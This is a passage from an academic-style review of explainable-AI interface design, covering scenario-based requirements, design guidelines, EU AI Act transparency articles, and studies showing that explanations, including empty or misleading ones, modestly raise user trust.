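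Sometimes the available method doesn't provide the information people want. One designer in the 2020 interviews worked on a tool for managing sales inventory and had tried LIME for feature attribution. With it, she could learn that a garment wouldn't sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

*Why these Explanations* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) suggests choosing explanations that fit how users reason. Helen is in effect weighing two hypotheses, that her mother is ill and that an aunt is visiting. Seven trips to the kitchen fit both, so the answer to her "why" question, though accurate, does little to help her choose. Sensor records of movement in the kitchen and bedroom at the same time would point to the aunt. No row of the table includes this information, because the designers turned Helen's doubts into questions one at a time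 and never asked what evidence would distinguish the two hypotheses.

The last step is to test the design with users. Liao's slides for a talk at the Royal Statistical Society describe repeated evaluation against the requirements that came out of the user research. The wording of those requirements affects what a test can reveal. If the requirement is that Helen should understand why she got the alert, the team can show people the screen and ask them to explain the reason in their own words. If she should also be able to tell a real emergency from a false alarm, the team needs to show people an example of each without saying which is which. People who would drive over in both cases understand the message but can't tell whether the emergency is real.

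### What people ask, and what they leave out

Users ask most about the case in front of them. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed often ranked "why" questions at the top, and these questions came up for every product. They arose most naturally when the system did something unexpected. A designer of a supply-chain tool explained that a manager who sees a prediction of late delivery needs the reason to decide what to do, because a phone call may fix a small problem but can't change the weather.

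Questions about performance repeatedly came last, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. The designers were reluctant to show accuracy figures because they thought that lay users would find them hard to interpret, and that accuracy on test data might not match what people experienced in use. One said that users would have to check the output anyway, because no system is right every time.

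A team that gave users only what they asked for might therefore leave out the error rate, which users need to decide how much to trust the system on average. Helen asks about false alarms because she has already had two, but a new user might not think to ask.

The interviews also recorded what designers thought their users needed, and all the designers worked for one company. Liao and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They report that product teams tended to worry about users trusting the AI too little and wanted explanations to improve adoption. These designers may more easily notice a doubtful user's questions than the questions an overconfident user fails to ask.

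Müller-Birn and colleagues built a system that groups YouTube comments by meaning, for use in media research. The media researcher on the project took the resulting picture of clusters for granted and did not reflect critically on its limits, such as bias in the language model that measured similarity. The team found it hard to collect explanation needs that the researcher was not yet aware of, so they decided to build an explanation interface first and watch how it affected the research, hoping that needs would emerge through use.

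In another project, they planned to explain to patients how differential privacy, a mathematical technique for protecting personal data, would affect the data that patients donated for research. They began with patients as the only audience, then discovered that clinical researchers also needed explanations. They can now use their scenarios to discuss the design with each group. This kind of oversight is fairly easy to correct in a scenario, since adding another actor takes only a few more paragraphs.

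### Fraud analysts

Banks employ analysts to review transactions that software flags as suspicious. In *Scenario-based requirements elicitation for user-centric explainable AI*, Cirqueira, Nedbal and colleagues (2020) developed scenarios with banking fraud experts to learn how these analysts work and what they would need from an explanation. They then reviewed the literature on fraud detection to see whether the scenarios applied beyond those experts.

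*Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, a follow-up by Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica, shows how such requirements can lead to a design. The researchers drew 13 analyst tasks from the scenarios and the literature and grouped them into seven requirements. One requirement is to show similar and dissimilar past cases, because analysts compare a suspicious case with others, cluster cases and contrast them. The researchers then searched 177 papers for explanation methods and matched the methods to the requirements. For comparing cases, they chose prototypes (typical examples) and "criticisms" (examples that don't fit the pattern). The work produced five design principles, the first of which is to show how confident the AI is and where it tends to fail.

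This is a much better basis for an interface than a chart that came with the software, because every element on the screen traces back to something analysts do. There is little evidence that the interface helps them decide. Three fraud experts from a partner bank each spent an hour discussing the principles and judged them clear and probably useful. No analyst reviewed a case with the interface, which existed only as a mock-up.

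The researchers also ran a simulation without users, training a model on a partner bank's transaction data. They altered the features listed as important in an explanation, counting the changes needed to flip the model's prediction, and then did the same with features chosen at random. For two kinds of feature attribution, altering the listed features flipped the prediction with fewer changes in six of eight customer cases. Cirqueira and colleagues treat the result as an estimate of how much confidence users would have in the explanations, but the test measures faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. As with the loan officer's counterfactual, even a perfectly faithful explanation may not show the analyst whether the model is right.

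### Forecasts of forced displacement

The best-documented use of scenario-based design is in Foresight, a system IBM and the Danish Refugee Council developed to forecast how many people in a country will have been displaced by war, violence or other pressures. *Scenario-based XAI for humanitarian aid forecasting* (Andres, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) presents scenarios of how aid planners work now and how they might work with such a system. Three themes emerged: planners wanted to see what causes displacement, their trust had several sides and was complicated by poor data, and they had to balance risks.

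*An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) describes a system whose designers interviewed staff in 13 field offices. The staff asked for timely information backed by solid analysis, with its limitations stated up front. The system went into use in 2020 with two countries and grew to cover more than 25, with about 100 active users a month. Several design choices reflect what users said. For instance, the screen reports errors as percentages because the non-technical audience preferred them to statistical measures such as mean squared error.

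Foresight's design scenarios describe an aid planner using the software, but analysts can also use Foresight to run "what-if" scenarios, in which they change a number, such as the level of conflict in a country, and see a new forecast. Humanitarian workers also use "scenario" to mean a description of how a situation might develop. ACAPS (2022), in a guide to scenario-building for crisis planning, recommends three to five significantly different descriptions, from which organisations can then draw up contingency plans. The Danish Refugee Council held scenario-building workshops with local staff and used Foresight to put numbers on the futures they described.

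To make a forecast, Foresight uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, with separate models for the current year and each of the next three. The obvious way to run a what-if scenario would be to change the conflict figures and ask these models again. Nair and colleagues found that the models behaved unreliably under such changes because there was too little data. They fitted a simple linear model for each theme instead and used it to estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in displacement that goes with a 1 per cent change in an indicator. The system then adjusts the original forecast:

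**what-if forecast = original forecast × (1 + elasticity × change in the indicator)**

If the forecast is 1,000,000 displaced people and the elasticity for conflict is 0.4, a 5 per cent rise in conflict would add 2 per cent, for a new forecast of 1,020,000. From this the analyst learns how displacement and conflict have moved together in the past, according to the linear model, but not how much conflict contributed to the original million, because the trees produced that figure without the linear model. For some countries, the elasticity is also only weakly linked to the country itself. Myanmar's own data gave no statistically significant elasticities, so Foresight uses an estimate from a group of 25 countries.

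Planners had asked about causes, but an elasticity doesn't necessarily describe one, so Nair and colleagues used a third kind of model, a diagram of how social and economic factors influence each other and displacement. Experts in workshops proposed the possible links, and an algorithm learned their strengths from data. The experts had identified many loops, but this kind of model can't contain them, so the designers removed the weakest link in each. For example, if conflict damages an economy and a weak economy contributes to conflict, the diagram can show only one of the two effects.

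The request for candour about limitations was similarly hard to meet. Each forecast comes with a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which should contain the true figure about half the time, but Nair and colleagues had too little data to check whether it does. They do report that Foresight tends to underestimate displacement and would have missed the Rohingya crisis of 2017, when close to a million people fled Myanmar. Its forecasts still came closer to the eventual numbers than the estimates in official response plans in 9 of 13 countries with comparable figures.

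Kbah and Gralla (2023), in *Understanding Enablers and Barriers for Deploying AI/ML in Humanitarian Organizations*, studied the project using public documents, most of them from the organisations involved. They concluded that getting people to use the tool was harder than finding data or building the model. The Danish Refugee Council helped adoption by presenting Foresight as an extra source of information for people who would still make the decisions themselves, but the tool's inability to predict unprecedented events held back wider use. Neither study measured whether planners rely on good forecasts and set aside bad ones. The case shows that scenarios can shape a system that an organisation uses for years, which most explanation research cannot show, but people can keep using a system while relying on it too much.

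### Interviewing people about imagined systems

Researchers also use scenarios to interview people about systems that don't exist yet. In *Situativität, Funktionalität und Vertrauen* (2024), Marquardt, Graf and colleagues presented 16 people in German healthcare, half of them doctors, with two scenarios set about ten years in the future. One was about diagnosis in an orthopaedic practice, and the other was about documentation in a rehabilitation clinic. Each scenario had three versions, with the AI having more influence in each. In the first version of the diagnosis scenario, the AI only marked abnormalities on images. In the second, it gave a written diagnosis with 95 per cent accuracy and no explanation. In the third, it recommended a diagnosis aloud with 80 per cent accuracy and showed reference cases on request.

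Many of the answers concerned when to explain. Most clinicians did not want an AI to explain anything during a consultation, where it might undermine their standing with the patient. One compared it to a colleague butting in uninvited. Away from the patient, they saw an explained diagnosis as a legitimate second opinion. A dermatologist said she would not trust the system unless it showed her how it had reached a diagnosis. A medical assistant preferred a system with no explanations, so that fewer questions would come up. She did not want responsibility for a diagnosis she was neither trained nor paid to make.

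A designer with only a list of explanation methods probably wouldn't have discovered any of this. But the interviews can't show which version would lead to better diagnoses. The second and third versions differ in accuracy, use of speech and whether they include an explanation, so even if everyone preferred one, it would be hard to tell why.

Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, studied the same setting as Wolf's original case, but with conversational AI instead of a silent monitor. They showed storyboards to 23 older adults in a "speed dating" study, in which participants react to one brief design idea after another. In the storyboards, a fictional robot gave routine reminders or emergency alerts and explained them. Some explanations drew on earlier conversations with the user, others on activity sensors or wearable devices. The researchers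 used drawings because a working prototype can lead people to judge an unfamiliar screen instead of considering what they need from the system.

What participants wanted from an explanation depended on how risky the situation seemed to them, and tone and framing mattered as well as content. They treated an explanation as part of a conversation in which they could ask more, and as a way to learn how urgent a message was and what to do about it. Some couples also saw explanations as a way to learn about each other's day, which a designer focused only on the accuracy of alerts would probably have missed. Mathur and colleagues studied perceptions and preferences, but what people prefer is a poor guide to what helps them decide, and no participant had to act on a reminder that might be wrong.

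### Do scenario-derived explanations improve reliance?

No published experiment appears to compare how people rely on explanations derived from scenarios with how they rely on explanations chosen in some other way. Müller-Birn and colleagues say they could not yet evaluate their choice of methods because their projects were still under way. Four years later, *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) found that practitioners still lacked complete design frameworks they could easily apply. It proposes one and illustrates it with an imagined case.

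Experiments on explanations usually test the explanations themselves rather than the method used to design them. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that researchers commonly compare an explanation with no explanation. Some compare several forms, such as the three that Tsai and colleagues designed for a COVID-19 symptom checker after a pilot study. Such a comparison may show which form works best, but it can't show whether how the designers arrived at that form made any difference.

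A direct test would be expensive because several design teams would have to build interfaces for the same model, half of them working from scenarios. Researchers would then compare users' RAIR and RSR between the two groups. With only one team in each group, any difference could be due to one team having better designers.

Advocates of scenario-based design can reply that the method is meant to find requirements and shouldn't be judged by whether the final explanation helps users spot errors. If the explanation doesn't help, the fault may lie in the explanation method, the model or the task, and the interviews may still have correctly identified what people wanted to know.

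The reply is fair, but it limits what anyone can claim for the method. Cirqueira and colleagues present tailored explanations as a way to enhance experts' trust in AI, and a history-taking method can't guarantee that. More trust also wouldn't be a success if the fraud model were poor.

Designers can make appropriate reliance one of the requirements. In Helen's case, the requirement would be that she drives over when Margaret is ill and goes back to sleep when the footsteps are her aunt's. The team would then have to include the false alarm in the scenario from the start, look for evidence that distinguishes the two nights, and count how many test participants make the right choice on each.

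## What do guidelines for explainable interfaces recommend, and what supports them?

A scenario describes what one group of users needs from one product. Guidelines are meant to apply to many products, so a team can use them before it has interviewed anyone. Many teams never do those interviews. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, reviewed 53 papers published up to May 2022. People took part in evaluating the system in 84.9 per cent of the papers, but only 28.3 per cent studied users before designing anything.

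### Five sets of guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi, Weld and colleagues, presents Microsoft's 18 guidelines, the best-known set. They are grouped by whether they apply at first use, during use, when the system is wrong, or over time. Only one is directly about explanation. It tells designers to make clear why the system did what it did, and is in the group for when the system is wrong. The researchers condensed more than 150 recommendations from industry and academic sources into the guidelines, then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of them in 20 popular AI products. This tested whether practitioners could understand and apply the guidelines, but not whether products that followed them led users to better decisions.

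Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, first published in 2019, has a chapter on explainability and trust. Its stated aim is close to calibrated trust, in that users should know when to trust a prediction and when to apply their own judgement. The advice draws on the experience of Google's product teams and on outside experts and research.

NIST, the US standards agency, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The principles describe a system more than a screen:

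- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

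The third principle is faithfulness under another name, and NIST keeps it separate from the accuracy of the decision.

In *Human-XAI Interaction* (2021), Chromik and Butz reviewed earlier explanation interfaces and derived four design principles. They recommend that designers add plain-language reasons to charts and highlights, let people follow up on a first explanation, offer several ways of explaining the same thing, and adapt explanations to what the user knows and is doing.

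*Explainable by Design* (Casey and Sousa, 2025), the most recent set, addresses a complaint that such principles are too general to settle what goes on a screen. It offers 14 guidelines on cards, each with questions for designers to ask themselves, along with five cards that introduce the theory and a decision tree for choosing interface patterns. Casey and Sousa developed the guidelines from a literature review and two expert reviews. In a workshop, designers then sorted patterns such as "caveat", "source citation" and "manual overrides" by whether they explain one output, the whole system or both.

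Four recommendations recur, though only the advice to fit the explanation to the user appears in every set.

| Recommendation | Microsoft | Google | NIST | Chromik and Butz | Casey and Sousa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal detail in stages | No separate guideline | Explain part, with more on request | No separate principle | Allow follow-ups to a first explanation | Show what the task requires, then more |
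| Fit the explanation to the user | Show information relevant to the current task | Aim for what users can understand | Make it understandable to its audience | Adjust to the user's knowledge and situation | Use several formats, for people with different abilities |
| Show limits and uncertainty | Make clear how well the system works; do less when in doubt | Decide whether and how to show confidence | Stay within the system's knowledge limits | No separate principle | Help users learn what the AI can do |
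| Let users question or correct the system | Make outputs easy to dismiss and correct | Give users feedback channels and control | No separate principle | Offer follow-ups and several kinds of explanation | Give users control before, during and after |

Of the four older sets of guidelines, only NIST's makes faithfulness a separate principle. Microsoft's guideline on making clear "why" presupposes that the reason shown is the real one, but doesn't require the designer to check. A team could apply all 18 of Microsoft's guidelines and still give the loan officer a readable chart that misdescribes the model.

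### Reveal detail in stages

Progressive disclosure means showing a brief explanation first and more detail on request, on the grounds that people have limited time and attention. The loan officer's screen might first show the word "reject" and one line, "Mainly because of low income and existing debts." A tap opens the full bar chart, and another opens the similar past customers.

Springer and Whittaker's *Progressive Disclosure* (2019) gives the idea some experimental support. In the first study, people expected a system to perform better if it was more transparent and gave incremental feedback. They no longer thought so after using it, apparently because the feedback was distracting and upset the simple rules of thumb they had formed. The second study suggested that people may benefit at first from simplified feedback that hides potential system errors.

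That last finding should concern designers who want users to rely on AI appropriately. Hiding errors may help a newcomer learn to use a system, but a loan officer needs to see them. If she has to tap to see the bar for existing debts, she may never connect it with the letter showing that the applicant has cleared those debts. Staging is safer when the first layer includes the evidence that could show the advice is wrong. Judging by their published summaries, none of the five sets makes this a separate guideline.

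*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of 146 papers, cites a study in which explanations at several levels, displayed side by side, increased users' confidence. It also describes Pieters's theoretical argument that too little detail can hinder trust and too much can lower confidence. In both accounts, confidence is something to protect, but the officer would be better off with less confidence in the 26 of every hundred recommendations that are wrong.

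### Fit the explanation to the user

Almost everyone agrees with this advice, but it leaves much undecided. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* sorts users into four groups by what they know and want. "Operators", such as bankers and doctors, have high domain knowledge but low technical knowledge, and use a model's outputs to support decisions. "Subjects", such as customers and patients, want to understand or contest a decision. The other two groups are developers and "validators", such as auditors.

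The officer might see the applicant's debts on screen as a share of income, a ratio she uses every day. The applicant would read in a plainly worded letter that the debts are high for someone on that salary. An auditor would get figures for the whole model.

Choosing the kind of explanation is harder. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* recommends counterfactuals for operators and subjects, and LIME and SHAP for developers and validators. SHAP is related to LIME and divides credit for an output among the input features. Cappuccio and colleagues found that designers tend to prefer SHAP for non-expert users, because a picture of what each feature contributed is intuitive. The paper's recommendation depends on what a person is trying to do, while the designers' preference depends on whether the person can read the explanation. A loan officer could find SHAP's bars easy to read and still not know whether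 to overrule the model.

The evidence in the review is mixed. Several papers recommend clear language without jargon, and one warns that designs that seem effective to developers often don't suit users. The review also recommends combining text and pictures to match users' "learning styles", an idea for which psychologists have found little support. Twenty-one of the reviewed studies did not specify their intended users, so it is unclear which users their explanations suited.

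### Show limits and uncertainty

The loan screen can do this in several ways, which help with different problems. A note at first use might show "This model is right about three times in four", which follows Microsoft's guideline on making clear how well a system works and helps the officer set her average level of trust. A label beside each recommendation, such as "low confidence", changes from case to case and so could help her decide which ones to check. The system can also withhold advice. Under NIST's fourth principle, the screen would show "no recommendation" if someone entered a small-business application into a model trained on personal loans.

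Google's guidebook suggests that designers can show confidence as a category (high, medium or low), a list of alternative answers or a number. It warns that numbers assume users have a good grasp of probability, and it allows designers to leave confidence out when showing it wouldn't help.

Showing the model's confidence in each case is more likely than most explanations to help users tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but only if the model's errors are concentrated where its confidence is low. If 20 of the 26 wrong recommendations and 20 of the 74 right ones are labelled "low confidence", the officer can concentrate on 40 files, half of which contain an error. If the label is spread evenly over right and wrong recommendations, it only takes up her time. A team can check where the errors fall using past data before designing the interface. Whether officers then use the label well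 has to be tested in experiments on confidence displays.

Cappuccio and colleagues list confidence scores, error figures and model uncertainty under the heading of transparency and trust, as ways to build trust, but an accurate display of these should sometimes reduce trust.

### Let users question or correct the system

The simplest version is a button to dismiss the recommendation. A more advanced screen would let the officer enter a different income and see how the recommendation changes, or mark the debts as settled and request a new score.

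Although those last two actions look alike, the officer tries a different income to learn about the model and corrects the debts to give it a fact it lacked. After the correction, the model's new recommendation may be better even if she hasn't understood anything about how it works. Of the four recommendations in the guidelines, allowing this kind of correction improves decisions most directly, but it doesn't help when the model has learned the wrong pattern from accurate data.

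Cappuccio and colleagues cite studies in which what-if exploration and guided navigation improved engagement and comprehension. In another study they cite, letting people question a reinforcement learning model (one that learns by trial and error) about its actions increased their trust and understanding. Better comprehension may help people rely on AI more appropriately, but it isn't enough on its own.

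Interfaces have offered less of this than the guidelines recommend. Cappuccio and colleagues count 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones, but the interactive ones can differ widely in what they let users do. Fewer than half of the interfaces in Nguyen and colleagues' earlier sample were interactive, and many of those only let people click through a fixed sequence. Just two let users converse with the system. Meyer and Zhu's study of 28 interfaces, summarised by Cappuccio and colleagues, found that designers often provided for "why" and "what if" questions but seldom for questions about how the whole model works or what data went into it. Such interfaces would usually not have answered Helen's question about whether the sensors could tell one person from another.

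### How researchers derived and tested the advice

Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed only papers that included a user study. Eighty papers gave design guidelines along with an interface, and ten proposed a framework without an interface. The guidelines were either lessons from evaluating an interface or implications of a broader framework. A lesson from one interface is a reasonable hypothesis about the next, but it may depend on the task, the model or the participants.

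What the researchers measured matters more. The two reviews count it as follows, with some papers appearing in several rows.

| What studies measured | Nguyen and colleagues (53 papers) | Cappuccio and colleagues (146 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 12 | 33 |
| Understanding | 19 | 30 |
| Satisfaction | 9 | 20 |
| Task performance | 14 | 14 |
| Reliance | No separate category | Not among the 14 most common measures |

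(Cappuccio and colleagues give 28 for trust in a second table, without explaining the difference.) The least common of their 14 measures appears six times, so at most six of the 146 papers can have listed reliance as a separate measure. Some of the studies of task performance may well have recorded whether people accepted wrong advice, but researchers asked about satisfaction at least three times as often as they listed reliance.

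This process is circular because researchers design an interface to increase trust, find that people trust it more, and then publish its features as guidelines. The guidelines are sound advice for increasing trust, but they are incomplete as advice on appropriate reliance because the same features could increase trust in a model that doesn't deserve any.

The effect of the interface is also hard to isolate. Nguyen and colleagues found that only one of the 53 papers they reviewed evaluated the interface by itself. The rest tested the whole system, in which the model, the explanation method and the layout all affect the result. If users of a new loan screen are more satisfied, the cause could be the staged detail, the correction button or a better model.

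Cappuccio and colleagues turned their findings into HERMES, a website where designers can filter guideline cards by field, type of user, type of model and three other criteria. For a medical system used by clinicians, for example, HERMES suggests placing explanations next to further information about the case. The researchers have not yet tested the website with designers, and they acknowledge that many of its guidelines are still too general for specialised uses.

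### C-XAI: designing for calibrated trust

Most guidelines treat calibrated trust as a hoped-for by-product, but Naiseh's doctoral thesis, *C-XAI* (Bournemouth University, 2021), makes it the purpose of a design method. Naiseh argues that earlier research often assumed people would engage with explanations, when in fact they read selectively. The thesis identifies two systematic errors people make, which are skipping explanations and misapplying the ones they read. One of its main examples is a tool that helps clinicians screen prescriptions.

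A "trust calibration risk" is a limitation in an interface's design that may stop users from calibrating their trust. The method centers on these risks and has four phases. First, the team identifies the people involved, the tasks they share with the AI and what each task requires the system to explain. Second, the team assesses the candidate explanation method and looks for trust calibration risks. Third, it selects and builds a design that reduces those risks. Fourth, it evaluates the design.

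IBM's loan demonstration has a flaw that the second phase could catch. It compared Robert with three past customers who had defaulted, but two of them barely resembled him. A method that always returns three customers will do so even when nobody in the records is much like the applicant, and a hurried loan officer might take three defaults as strong evidence. An ordinary checklist that covers only whether the interface shows similar cases would have missed this problem. A team using C-XAI could set a minimum similarity and have the screen display "only one close match".

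Naiseh and three colleagues also published five design principles from this research in *Explainable Recommendation: When Design Meets Trust Calibration* (2021): design for engagement, challenge habitual actions, guide attention, add friction, and support training and learning. Friction means deliberately slowing some actions, which goes against the usual aim of making an interface as smooth as possible. But a smooth interface can also make it easy for someone approving dozens of prescriptions to skip the explanations.

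The thesis evaluated C-XAI with domain experts and end users for its effectiveness, completeness and clarity, and for how well it helped different stakeholders communicate. Naiseh reports that the method helped them understand the design problem and develop interfaces intended to support calibration, which is good evidence that people can use it. Testing whether the resulting interfaces improve reliance would require comparing C-XAI with other design methods, as is still needed for scenario-based design.

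### What the EU AI Act requires

Explanation is also becoming a legal requirement for some systems. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, permits "high-risk" uses but sets its strictest conditions for them. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Three articles of the Act concern explanation, and each protects different people.

Article 13 requires the company that supplies the model to make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions covering such things as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

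Under Article 14, the loan officer, or whoever else oversees the system, must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Suppliers must also provide the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. The article defines this bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

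Under Article 86, the applicant herself has the right to ask the bank to explain a decision based on such a system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but not critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

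None of the three articles prescribes a particular form of explanation, such as a bar chart or a counterfactual. Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't limit how often they may accept wrong advice. A person can be aware of a bias and still have it. A warning at the top of the loan screen would be an easy way to address the article's wording, but it might not change the officer's decisions.

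The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules that include Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 86, but it softened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff's AI literacy and must now take measures to support it.

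Article 86 was not postponed, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then. Under the amended text, a high-risk system already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using a 2026 scoring model, with its 2026 explanations, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

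Technical standards are supposed to turn these broad duties into something an engineer can build and test. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others.

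## Do explanations make people trust AI more?

On average, explanations increase trust slightly. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them.

A correlation of 0.20 means that explanations and trust share about 4 per cent of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. Suppose half of a large bank's loan officers work with explanations and half without, and trust scores follow a bell curve. At this correlation, a randomly chosen officer with explanations would report more trust than a randomly chosen officer without them about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations made no difference. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract but weak later in the paper. On the scale they use, anything from 0.1 to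 0.3 is weak.

The results also vary a lot around the average. About 78 per cent of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so some explanations probably raise trust a good deal and others hardly at all. Sixty of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and the other 30 were qualitative. This is puzzling, because Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies without statistics, and it is hard to know what those 30 contributed to the average.

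Recent experiments, which can show that the explanation caused the rise, also find modest gains. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts of the kind explanation software produces, such as a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with a text about it by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. With the text, trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. People also felt they understood the model better, and that feeling statistically accounted for 0.24 points of the 0.26-point rise in trust. The researchers did not test whether people's understanding had actually improved.

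However, the text did more than interpret the chart. Truss and colleagues had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant accuracy improvements, and the text for the circuit board ended by stating that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. The chart did not include this information. Some participants may have trusted the system more because they had read that it works, which is a sensible reason but has little to do with explanation.

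In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations given as rules, charts or sentences all raised scores on a trust questionnaire. Rules, for example, raised the total from 56.4 to 59.9, less than half a standard deviation. If explanations raise trust in any format, their content may matter less than designers hope.

### Explanations with no content

The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had a researcher ask to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed when given no reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

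Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, used the same method with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described what the algorithm calculated and how certain it was. The other ten saw sentences that only sounded like explanations, for example, that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

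| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (median, out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy (median, out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

More people felt they understood the algorithm after reading an empty explanation than after reading a real one. With ten people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. The empty explanations also had some content. One promised that the user would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they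 may have been responding to the promise.

Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in much of the other evidence. When researchers compare an explanation with no explanation, they can't tell whether trust rose because of what the explanation said or just because users were given one. Eiband and colleagues recommend also testing an empty explanation, much as drug trials use a placebo.

Explanations don't always make people trust AI more. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers, with advice from an AI. Participants who also saw bogus explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants generally leaned towards their own intuition. In contrast, *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) had 162 people use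 an unreliable system for a task in which it was hard to judge whether the system was right. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported more trust than those who saw only the system's predictions.

### Explanations that leave out the problem

An explanation with plenty of content can still raise trust for a bad reason if it omits whatever would have put people off. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately built such a case. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend while on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use past jail time and past failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted.

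They also generated three explanations of the model, each a set of if-then rules that matched the model's output for at least 97 per cent of defendants. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
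|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

An explanation that never mentions race can match the decisions of a model that uses race, because other facts can stand in for it. Suppose a loan model rejected everyone from one ethnic group, and that all members of this group, and nobody else, lived in two postcodes. The explanation "rejects applicants from these two postcodes" would match the model's decisions every time and still be wrong about what the model used. Machine learning researchers call this match "fidelity", and Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead in this way.

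The students looked for race and gender in the rules and rejected the model when they found them, which is how designers hope people will use an explanation. They responded to the explanation's content, which misled them, whereas people in the nutrition study seemed to respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Each percentage comes from only about ten answers, though a gap between 10 and 88 per cent is unlikely to be chance. When another six students could ask for different kinds of explanation, such as how the model treated defendants of each race, only one trusted the model.

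### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools that draw charts of how a model works. The model predicted people's incomes, and the researchers had planted six problems for the participants to find. For example, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which put a sharp spike in the chart for age.

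On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, but two participants found the charts unclear and largely gave up on them. Average trust scores were 3.70 before people used the tools and 3.90 afterwards, so a trust questionnaire would hardly have revealed the problem.

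Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence that the model was reasonable than the group that saw the correct charts, so they hadn't ignored the content altogether. But both groups rated the model about equally ready for deployment. When asked what the scores in a chart for a single case represented, 5.6 per cent of participants answered accurately, and 54.6 per cent did not understand the scores at all. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

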